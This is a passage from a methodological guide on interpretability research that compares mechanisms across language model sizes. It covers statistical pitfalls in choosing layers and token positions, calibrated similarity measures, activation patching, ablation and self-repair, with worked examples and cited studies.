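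| Training step | Tokens seen | Exponent $\alpha$ | Fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 25,000 | 52 billion | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.68 | 0.99 |

From step 25,000 onward, the exponent and the match counts at a fixed size hardly change. The 410M models had 5,154 matches at step 25,000 and 5,178 at the end of training, after nearly six times as much text. By the end, matched neurons made up 17% of all neurons in the 14M models and 5% in the 410M models. This is good evidence that token exposure doesn't explain the trend over these sizes. But the control doesn't separate width from depth, and it stops at 410M, while the main result extends to models of about 30B.

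The choice of checkpoint also matters. At step 1,000 the exponent is above 1, which would mean that the fraction of neurons that are shared grows with model size. A study of that checkpoint alone would have reported the opposite trend.

### What a handful of related models can show

With four models, a correlation between size and a measurement needs an absolute value above 0.95 to reach p = 0.05 (two-sided). The threshold is 0.88 for five models, 0.81 for six and 0.71 for eight. A two-sided permutation test on four models can't reach 0.05, because a perfect increasing or decreasing order has a one-in-twelve probability by chance. A real trend with moderate scatter will therefore often miss the threshold, so a nonsignificant result from four models is poor evidence that the measurement doesn't change with size.

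These thresholds assume that the models are independent draws from some population. But models in one family share their training text, tokeniser and recipe, so any peculiarity of the recipe can affect all of them. Biderman and colleagues also trained a second copy of each Pythia model on text with near-duplicates removed. Including both copies raises the number of models from 8 to 16, but doesn't provide 16 independent observations.

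Adding families brings in models that share less, but pooling them in one correlation can reverse the trend. Suppose a probe has these AUROC values (all invented):

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.1B: 0.80 | 0.5B: 0.82 | 1B: 0.84 |
| Family B | 7B: 0.60 | 14B: 0.62 | 70B: 0.64 |

The rank correlation is +1 within each family but −0.54 across all six models, because family B's models are larger and score lower. The lower scores might come from family B's training data or tokeniser rather than model size.

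The researcher should first calculate the trend within each family. A regression that gives each family its own baseline can then combine the trends. Family B shares no sizes with the other family, so no adjustment can show whether it scores lower because of its size or its recipe. Choosing families with overlapping sizes makes this easier to judge. Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size, such as Pythia-1.4B with OPT-1.3B, and fitted a separate curve for each combination of families.

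### Which models the finding applies to

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a claim about one model to models nobody has examined. Researchers study particular models, each with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, but usually want to learn about a wider population. Trott argues that the field has no clear way to define that population or a representative sample of it. The available models are not a representative sample, because research and commercial interests determine which models exist.

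The answer also depends on what is supposed to carry over. Trott suggests five possibilities: a component's function, its position, when it develops during training, how it relates to other components, and where it lies in the space of possible weights.

Trott tested two of these, position and development, on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M. The heads consistently emerged at around step 1,000, but their position varied. In the 14M model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A claim about when these heads form would generalise across the runs much better than a claim about which layer they form in.

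Larger models also developed the heads slightly earlier, and their peak attention to the preceding token was higher. The peak is the maximum over all heads in a model, so some of the increase could come from larger models having more heads. The 410M model has eight times as many as the 70M model.

### What new training runs add

Most comparisons use one training run per size, so an apparent effect of size could be an accident of one run. A new run with a different random seed starts from different weights and usually sees the data in a different order. Van der Wal and colleagues released nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M, giving ten per size with the originals. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs, but two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, and both had spikes in their training loss. A researcher who picked one run per size at random would have a one-in-five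 chance of getting an outlier at 410M. Because that is the largest of the five sizes, the outlier would strongly influence the slope.

Variation between runs may depend on model size. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small model configurations, with 50 runs each for those with two, four or eight layers and five runs each for those with 12. They matched each attention head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5, and deeper models diverged more in their middle layers. The 12-layer models were also trained on different data and more of it, so comparing them with the shallower models doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Still, a researcher shouldn't assume that the spread between runs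 of a small model also applies to a large one.

Repeating runs of the same architectures doesn't increase the number of model sizes compared. Trott's 36 runs give a much better estimate for each of four architectures, but they can't show whether width, depth or the number of heads caused the differences between those architectures. Pythia has no comparable set of repeated runs above 410M, so variation between runs is hardest to estimate for the larger models.

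## Choosing layers when models differ in depth

Layer 12 is the final layer of Pythia-160M, the midpoint of Pythia-410M and a third of the way up Pythia-12B. A researcher comparing a mechanism across these models needs a rule for which layers to measure. Each of the usual rules assumes something about how layers correspond between models.

| Rule | What it assumes | How it can create a false trend |
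|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer number, such as layer 12 | A computation takes the same number of steps in every model | A mechanism that always sits mid-network seems to fade in deeper models |
| Fixed relative depth, such as 0.5 | Deeper models stretch the same sequence of computations evenly | A mechanism that drifts away from that depth seems to weaken |
| Best layer | The highest-scoring layer plays the same role in every model | Deeper models get more chances at a lucky high score |
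| Average over layers | The mechanism occupies the same fraction of layers in every model | A mechanism that always uses three layers seems to weaken as depth grows |
| Whole layer profile | Nothing at the measuring stage, but lining up two profiles needs an assumption about correspondence | The researcher can point to whichever part of the profile shows a trend |

Averaging scores across layers misleads most when a mechanism is confined to a few layers. If a mechanism scores 0.4 at three layers and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.10 in a 12-layer model and 0.015 in an 80-layer one. However, averaging tends to cancel noise, whereas picking the best layer pushes the score upward.

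### How layers correspond between models

Most of the evidence supports matching layers by relative depth as a first approximation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each predicted the larger model's activations. Maps between layers at the same relative depth predicted best. They concluded that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one than one doing entirely new computations. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports the same stretching in transformers of different depths trained on the same data, if they had enough layers to do the task.

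Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models with between 1B and 70B parameters. At each layer, they found the ten nearest neighbours of every text in a sample of 2,048, and counted two layers as similar if each text had the same neighbours in both. The most similar layers in two models were usually at about the same relative depth.

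However, the stretching was uneven when the models differed greatly in size. Between Mistral-7B, with 32 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, with 80, the early layers matched almost one to one, the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller model, and the late layers all looked fairly similar. If a mechanism sits at layer 15 in both models, where the layers match almost one to one, its relative depth is 0.47 in Mistral-7B and 0.19 in Llama-3.1-70B. A plot of relative depth would therefore show it much earlier in the larger model, even though it comes after the same number of layers in both.

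Wolfram and Schein also ran a significance test on every pair of models, but it can't distinguish between the rules. The test compares layer pairs inside a diagonal band with those outside it. For models with 32 and 80 layers, the band pairs layer $j$ of the shallower model with layers $j$ to $j+48$ of the deeper one. That range includes the layer with the same number, the layer at the same relative depth, and the layer equally far from the top. The significant results show that models go through similar stages in a similar order, but not how to line those stages up.

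If a mechanism may sit early in the network, its profile is worth plotting against both layer number and relative depth. A researcher could also match layers by their similarity on unrelated text, as Wolfram and Schein measured it, and compare the mechanism at the matched layers.

Matching by relative depth can also mean searching more candidates in larger models. *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, a guide to testing circuits in three sizes of GPT-2, matches attention heads by role and relative depth. One of its examples is "name mover" heads, which copy a name into the answer, at relative depths between 0.6 and 0.8. That range covers two layers and 24 heads in GPT-2 small but seven layers and 140 heads in GPT-2 large, so it is easier to find a head that fits the description in the larger model.

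Stretching also complicates activation patching, whichever layer the researcher picks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that deeper models take smaller steps. Suppose the attention outputs in the middle half of a network raise a logit difference by 1.2 in total, split equally across layers. That is 0.2 from each of six layers in a 12-layer model, but 0.05 from each of 24 layers in a 48-layer model. Patching a single layer's attention output would then show an effect four times smaller in the deeper model, although the mechanism as a whole has the same effect in both. To avoid this, the researcher can patch the attention outputs of the whole band at once, or patch the residual stream, which already holds the running total.

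### Why the best layer favours deeper models

Suppose a probe finds nothing at any layer, so that its scores differ from chance only by noise. Let the noise at each of $M$ layers be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score is below some value $x$ only if all $M$ scores are, so

$$P(\text{highest score} \le x) = \Phi(x/\sigma)^M,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. Since $\Phi$ is less than 1, adding layers lowers this probability for every $x$, and the highest score tends to rise. With $\sigma = 0.03$, the expected values are:

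| Layers | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Expected maximum score above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.049 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.062 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.073 |

If the score is AUROC, the probe seems to improve from 0.549 to 0.573 as depth grows, even though none of the models has any signal.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a more general bound that needs neither normal nor independent noise:

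$$E[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score under chance and $C$ is a constant. The bound holds if each score exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The probability that at least one of $M$ scores does so is then at most $Me^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. This limit is at least 1 until $t$ reaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$, so values of $t$ up to that point add at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$ to the expected maximum. The limit then falls so quickly that larger values add at most $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log M}$. For two or more layers, these two terms sum to less than $3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, so $C = 3$ is large enough.

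The upper bound is too loose to estimate the inflation well. For 80 layers it allows 6.3 standard deviations, while independent normal noise produces 2.43. It is more useful for showing how slowly the inflation can grow, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only a third between 12 and 80 layers. Searching over pairs of layers involves many more comparisons, and matching every layer of a 24-layer model with every layer of a 32-layer model gives $M = 768$.

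In a real study, the size of this inflation depends on the shape of the layer profile. If one layer's true score is 0.2 above all the others, noise of 0.03 will almost never change which layer scores highest, and the best score is nearly unbiased. If the profile is flat and the signal is weak, the best score is inflated by almost the full amount.

Correlation between layers reduces how much noise raises the best score when there are more layers to search. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and researchers usually test their probes on the same items, so an unlucky set of items lowers all their scores. Suppose the noise at each layer has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise at any two layers has correlation $r$. The shared part of the noise moves every layer's score equally, so only the remainder, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$, affects which layer scores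 best. At $r = 0.9$, the expected increase in the best score from searching 80 layers instead of 12 falls from 0.024 to 0.008. If each layer of a deeper model changes the stream less, its neighbouring layers may also be more strongly correlated, and 80 layers may offer few more independent chances of a high score than 32.

Treating correlated layers as independent can also make evidence look far stronger than it is. Wolfram and Schein's largest p-value for any two models was 0.0000008 when they treated all layer pairs as independent, but about 0.005 when they allowed for dependence by resampling blocks of 5 × 5 neighbouring layers.

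Choosing the layer on one set of items and measuring it on another, as Armstrong did, keeps a lucky choice from inflating the reported score. With few items, though, the researcher will sometimes choose a layer that isn't truly the best, which biases the score slightly downward. Held-out items also don't correct scores that are above zero by chance at every layer, a problem that affects some measures of similarity between models.

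### A calibration that repeats the search

Gröger and colleagues developed a correction for both problems while re-examining the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that as neural networks grow more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from text and another from images. As evidence, Huh and colleagues found that the more capable a language model is, the more its arrangement of captions resembles vision models' arrangement of the matching images.

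The result depends on how one measures similarity. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations for the same $n$ items, with one row per item and each column centred on zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the pairs of items with large inner products in one model also have large ones in the other. It therefore compares the overall geometry.

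Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. For each item, the researcher finds the $k$ nearest items in each model and calculates the fraction that both lists share, then averages these fractions over all items. If three of an image's ten nearest neighbours correspond to three of its caption's ten nearest neighbours, that item scores 0.3.

Model width inflates CKA. For unrelated representations of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ (with independent entries of unit variance), Gröger and colleagues show that the expected sum of squared covariances between the two sets of dimensions is $d_x d_y/(n-1)$. This is always positive, and the chance level of CKA grows with $d/n$, the ratio of width to the number of items. Inflation also occurs when the representations are related. In a constructed case where the true CKA can be arbitrarily low, the measured value still approaches 1 as width grows with $n$ fixed.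 The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Depth adds the inflation from searching, because studies commonly report the maximum over all pairs of layers. The correction applies that same search to data with no real correspondence:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T$.
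2. Shuffle the items of one model so that captions no longer match their images, using the same shuffle at all of its layers.
3. Recompute every layer pair and keep the new maximum.
4. Repeat the shuffling 200 to 500 times, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the 95th percentile of all the maxima, including the observed one.
5. Report $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $T$ is below $\tau$.

Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlations between layers, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate how many independent comparisons the search is equivalent to. It also matters whether the correction comes before or after the search. Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models from pure noise, each with 2 to 128 layers. The maximum CKA rose with depth, both without correction and when they corrected each layer pair before taking the maximum. The rise disappeared only when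 they repeated the search in each shuffled run.

The procedure adapts easily to a probe. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe at every layer on the same shuffled labels, records the best score, and repeats. If the items come in prompt pairs, the labels should be swapped within pairs, because Gröger and colleagues warn that shuffling must preserve any grouping in the data.

### The retest and the replies

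For the retest, Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 image–text pairs from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models. This gave 204 model pairs, with $d/n$ ranging from 0.19 to 8. They correlated each similarity measure with a ranking of the language models by capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small-sample bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
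| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on overall geometry. They found the same contrast when comparing video models with language models. However, a correlation of 0.45 is not close to zero, and the 204 pairs amount to far fewer independent observations because they reuse the same 12 language models.

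Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) objected in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself could have removed the trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest where the activations vary in many directions. These layers largely determine the threshold $\tau$, but the observed maximum may come from quite different layers.

In an invented example, a small model's best match is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model's is 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so calibration turns an increase with model size into a decrease. But if the large model's best match came from a pair of layers whose own threshold was 0.20, calibrating that pair alone would give 0.31, and the score would still increase with model size.

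Shi and colleagues tested this in four language model families. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between language model size and maximum CKA, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when it was measured at mid-depth or at the last layer instead of by searching across layers. The choice of layer rule alone determined whether larger models seemed to converge.

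This doesn't establish that overall geometry converges. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so the exact p-values for their trends couldn't be below 1/6. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that its sign wouldn't change. The CKA trend at mid-depth in BLOOMZ depended on preprocessing too. It was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −1.00 when they only scaled each vector to unit length.

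The two teams also got different results for CKA corrected for small-sample bias. Calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' model families, but lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' retest. Some of the gap may arise because Gröger and colleagues pooled all the families into one correlation, whereas Shi and colleagues calculated trends within families.

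The shuffling test is still a sound way to check whether two models are more similar than expected by chance. But all 204 pairs pass it, so a trend among them depends on how much the calibration subtracts from each score, and the test's guarantee against false positives doesn't determine the right amount to subtract. Reporting calibrated scores at one or two fixed depths beside the calibrated maximum would show whether the subtraction is producing the trend.

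Two other replies concern what the surviving trend means. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied the same calibration to a global measure that ignores distances. They linked all the items into one network with the shortest possible total link length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with capability, and the trend flattened as they required closer agreement on distances. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined items to their nearest neighbours, so the measure mostly repeats local information.

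Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the nearest-neighbour result is coarse, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items is about 1% of the set. With a million items, the trend vanished for ten neighbours and reappeared when they raised the number of neighbours to 1% of the set. On this evidence, stronger language models agree more with vision models about broad groupings, but there is little sign that they agree more about fine distinctions.

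### Why the location of a peak is unstable

Claims that a mechanism shifts in depth between models often rest on the layer where a score peaks. The peak's location is usually much less certain than its height, because a smooth profile is nearly flat at its top. Suppose an 80-layer model's true score falls by only 0.01 over the 8 layers (10% of its depth) on either side of the peak, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Then 17 layers have true scores within one standard deviation of the best. Noise can make any of them score highest while hardly changing the highest score.

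Noise can move the reported best layer much further when a profile has two peaks. For example, a probe in a 32-layer model might have a true AUROC of 0.900 at layer 4 and 0.895 at layer 28, with independent noise of 0.01 at each. Layer 28 would score higher about 36% of the time, which would move the reported peak from a relative depth of 0.125 to 0.875 while the best score stayed near 0.90. Jumps of this size occur in the evaluation-awareness results that Manek reports for Qwen 2.5.

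When probe scores reach their ceiling, the peak layer can appear to shift with model size even if the scores have no noise. Suppose a large model's probe has an AUROC of exactly 1.00 at every layer from 30% to 90% of its depth. Common argmax functions return the first of the tied layers, at 30%. If a small model's probe has a single peak of 0.97 at 50% depth, the peak appears earlier in the large model because of how the software breaks ties.

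Resampling shows how reliable a peak is. The researcher draws a new set of test items from the original set, with replacement, and recalculates the score at every layer. Using the same draw for every layer preserves the correlation between their scores, and prompt pairs should stay together. After repeating this perhaps a thousand times and recording the peak each time, the researcher can plot how often each layer scores highest. To include uncertainty from fitting the probe, the researcher must also resample the training items and refit the probe in each repetition.

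The full distribution of peak locations is more informative than an average or an interval. In the two-peak example, the average location over many draws would lie between layers 4 and 28, where the score may never peak. A study should also recalculate every model's peak in each repetition and report how often the claimed trend appears. If the peak moves earlier with model size in only 60% of repetitions, the order of the original peaks is weak evidence for the trend.

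An average weighted by importance is steadier than a single winning layer. Csordás and colleagues define a "depth score",

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$. They used it to ask whether harder problems engage later layers of a model, and found no evidence that they do. For a comparison across sizes, $d$ has to be divided by the number of layers. The importance scores also need their chance level subtracted first, since a constant amount at every layer pulls the average toward the middle of the network, and does so most in models with a weak signal. Even then, two profiles of very different shapes can have the same depth score, so the profiles themselves belong beside it.

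## Choosing token positions and the intervention

After setting a rule for choosing the layer, the researcher still has to choose a token position and decide what should replace the activation there.

### Which position to measure

Common choices are the final token of the prompt, the last token of the subject (the name or phrase the prompt is about), every token, or an average over tokens. The results can differ greatly, as Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, found when they asked models about invented drug names. "Dimicillin" ends in the real suffix "-cillin", which signals an antibiotic, while "dimiglimto" has the same invented stem and an invented ending. They patched activations from prompts with real suffixes into runs without them, one layer and one position at a time, keeping only prompts of equal token length so that positions lined up. The score was the rise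 in the probability of the definition that matched the suffix. These are the peak effects in Meditron3, a 7B medical model with 28 layers:

| Position | Peak effect | Layer of peak |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the name | 0.004 | 1 |
| Middle tokens of the name | 0.023 | 0 |
| Second-to-last token of the name | 0.086 | 3 |
| Last token of the name | 0.176 | 4 |
| First token after the name | 0.011 | 14 |
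| Final token of the prompt | 0.273 | 25 |

Measuring only the last token of the name would place the mechanism near the bottom of the network, while measuring only the prompt's final token would place it near the top. Mo and colleagues suggest that the model first computes the suffix's meaning at the end of the name, then moves the result to the final token. The name's first token has almost no effect because the names usually differ only in later tokens, which can't affect its activations.

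All the patched models had about 7B parameters, so these results don't show the effect of size. But a position rule can create an apparent trend with size if the effect moves from one position to another at a different relative depth in larger models. Suppose it moves from the subject's last token to the final token at a relative depth of 0.6 in a small model and 0.4 in a large one, and a researcher patches the residual stream at 0.5. At the subject's last token, the patch restores most of the effect in the small model and little in the large one. At the final token, the pattern reverses. The mechanism seems to weaken with size at the first position and strengthen at the second, and an average of the two may show no change.

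*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) provides some evidence of such a shift. It covers sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", which can end there, and "The man knows that the teacher liked", which needs an object such as "her". In Pythia 1B, a few attention heads in the middle layers carry information about "who" to the final token. In models with more layers, this happened in earlier layers, and so at a smaller relative depth. The difference followed the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which both have 32 layers, had similar results, while Gemma 3 1B, with ten more layers than Pythia 1B, made the transfer earlier. Five models from two families are too few to establish a general pattern, but measuring at a fixed middle depth at the final token would be risky for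 this mechanism.

Averaging over tokens adds a problem when tokenisers differ. If only the last token of a name carries an effect, and that effect is 0.18, the average over the name is 0.09 when the tokeniser splits it into two tokens and 0.045 when it splits it into four. If the larger models come from the family whose tokeniser makes fewer splits, the effect seems to grow with model size. Using only the last token avoids this, but that token might be "cillin" in one family and "lin" in another, and a model may need extra layers to combine the smaller pieces. Mo and colleagues found no significant link between how a tokeniser split a drug name and how much the model relied on the name's suffix, but they tested the models' answers, not the location of patching effects. These problems don't arise within a series of models that share a tokeniser.

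Patching "every token" can mean patching all positions at once, or patching each position separately and reporting the largest effect. Patching the residual stream at all positions of one layer reproduces the clean run in any model, so patching all positions at once is informative only when the patch covers part of a layer, such as one head's output. Searching positions for the largest effect has the same bias as searching for the best layer, with more candidates. A 20-token prompt gives 240 layer-position pairs in a 12-layer model and 1,600 in an 80-layer one. It is safer to map the effect across all pairs in each model, since this shows whether a difference between models at one position is really a difference in the layer at which information leaves that position.

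### How to build the corrupted prompt

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) is an early systematic comparison of patching methods. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens or by swapping those tokens for similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

Noise and token swaps gave different evidence about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at the subject's last token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher than the nearly flat peak from token swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token swaps gave the sharper result.

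They suspect that noise pushes a model into internal states that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, some heads detect that John appears twice, "S-inhibition" heads steer later heads away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. On clean prompts, the name movers gave Mary 0.58 of their attention. Under noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered about half of the lost logit difference under noise, but all of it after a token swap.

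The choice of token to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps where possible. Swaps also suit comparisons across sizes because every model receives the same text. Noise scaled to each model's token vectors may disrupt a small model more than a large one, and the trend across sizes would then partly reflect differences in resistance to noise.

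They also patched several adjacent layers together, which typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. A fixed window, like a single layer, covers a smaller fraction of a deeper model. Five layers are 42% of GPT-2 small but only 10% of GPT-2 XL.

### Which run receives the patch

Zhang and Nanda patched clean activations into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. They left the reverse, noising, for later work. Let $Y(p,h)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ with one head's output taken from prompt $h$, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. The two effects are

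$$\text{denoising} = Y(0,1)-Y(0,0), \qquad \text{noising} = Y(1,1)-Y(1,0).$$

Denoising and noising a head have equal effects only if the head's effect doesn't depend on what the rest of the network is processing. If either of two heads can supply the answer, denoising one restores it, but noising one changes nothing because the other still supplies it. If the answer needs both heads, noising one removes the answer, but denoising one doesn't restore it.

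Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, with none repeated. Some heads changed rank dramatically:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
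| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |

Earlier researchers found the backup name mover heads by removing the name movers and seeing which other heads then mattered. Four of these backup heads behave like name movers, and their ranks fell from 4–12 under denoising to 15–128 under noising. The heads that detect the repeated name ranked higher under noising than under denoising. Restoring one of them in a prompt without a repeated name has almost no effect, but corrupting one in a clean prompt cuts off information that the S-inhibition heads depend on.

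Neither the noising nor the denoising ranking is the correct one, and how much they differ depends on the prompts and the model. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation was lowest in GPT-2 medium, at 0.15, and higher in the larger GPT-2 XL, so agreement doesn't fall steadily with size. Still, a trend in noising effects may not appear in denoising effects. The 54-specification grid uses only denoising, and a noising version would belong in a separate multiverse.

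### What to put in a component's place

Many studies use ablation, which removes a component's contribution without using a matched corrupted prompt. They replace the component's output with zero, its average, or its output on a randomly drawn text ("resampling"). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats these as different doses of one intervention. A dose of +1 keeps the clean activation, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two prompts of a pair, and −1 replaces it with its value on the other prompt.

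Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on a true statement and −1 on a false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Now suppose the activations in a larger model are 3 and 1. The gap is the same, but setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, when −1 would be enough to reach the value for a false one. The larger model would seem to depend more on this neuron because it received a stronger intervention.

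Replacement also affects the final normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change in the correct token's logit when nothing else responds:

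$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head's own output adds directly to the logit. If the logit is 10, $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.15, removing this helpful head raises the logit by $0.20-0.153$, or about 0.05.

On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, replacing its output with a resampled one shrank the divisor 91% of the time, compared with 99% for the average output and 100% for zero. Each head probably makes up a smaller part of the residual stream in a large model with many heads, so this distortion may shrink with model size, but Rushing and Nanda didn't test that in this experiment.

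### Self-repair and model size

When researchers ablate a component, later components often compensate for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in Chinchilla 7B, where removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda found such "self-repair" for individual heads across several model families and sizes, although it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

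Self-repair that varies with model size would bias any trend in ablation effects. For example, a head might contribute 1.0 logit in both a small and a large model. If the rest of the network restores 80% of the loss in the small model and 20% in the large one, the measured effects are 0.2 and 0.8 logits, and the head seems four times as important in the large model.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that repair varies. They zeroed groups of heads that retrieve the correct name in the IOI task in six Pythia models. They chose each group so that zeroing it would remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then measured how much the logit difference fell.

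| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the full loss, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of it. Anyone who judged retrieval heads by ablation alone would conclude that they hardly matter in models below 2.8B parameters.

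Copy suppression, in which certain heads lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict, partly explains this. These heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. When the retrieval signal disappears, the suppression does too, so the smaller model has more to regain. Larger models do have backup heads. Preventing selected ones from responding in the 12B model increased the damage by 0.30 logits, but the combined response of all the remaining heads restored little.

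This is good evidence for one templated task in one model series, with a single training run per size. Gupta and colleagues also damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights at lower precision, and the unrepaired share again rose overall with size, in Pythia and a second family, OPT. They removed groups of heads, so we don't know how large the bias is for single heads, and even its direction could differ on other tasks.

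Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is opposition that was already there before the ablation, as with copy suppression. In four models of 7–9B, they varied the dose given to the one or two neurons that carried most of a true-or-false judgement. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they tested, 68 responded linearly to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the signal. If compensation grows in proportion to the dose, comparing repair across model sizes requires matched interventions. Gupta and colleagues matched the contribution they removed from each model, which is a better control than matching the number of heads.

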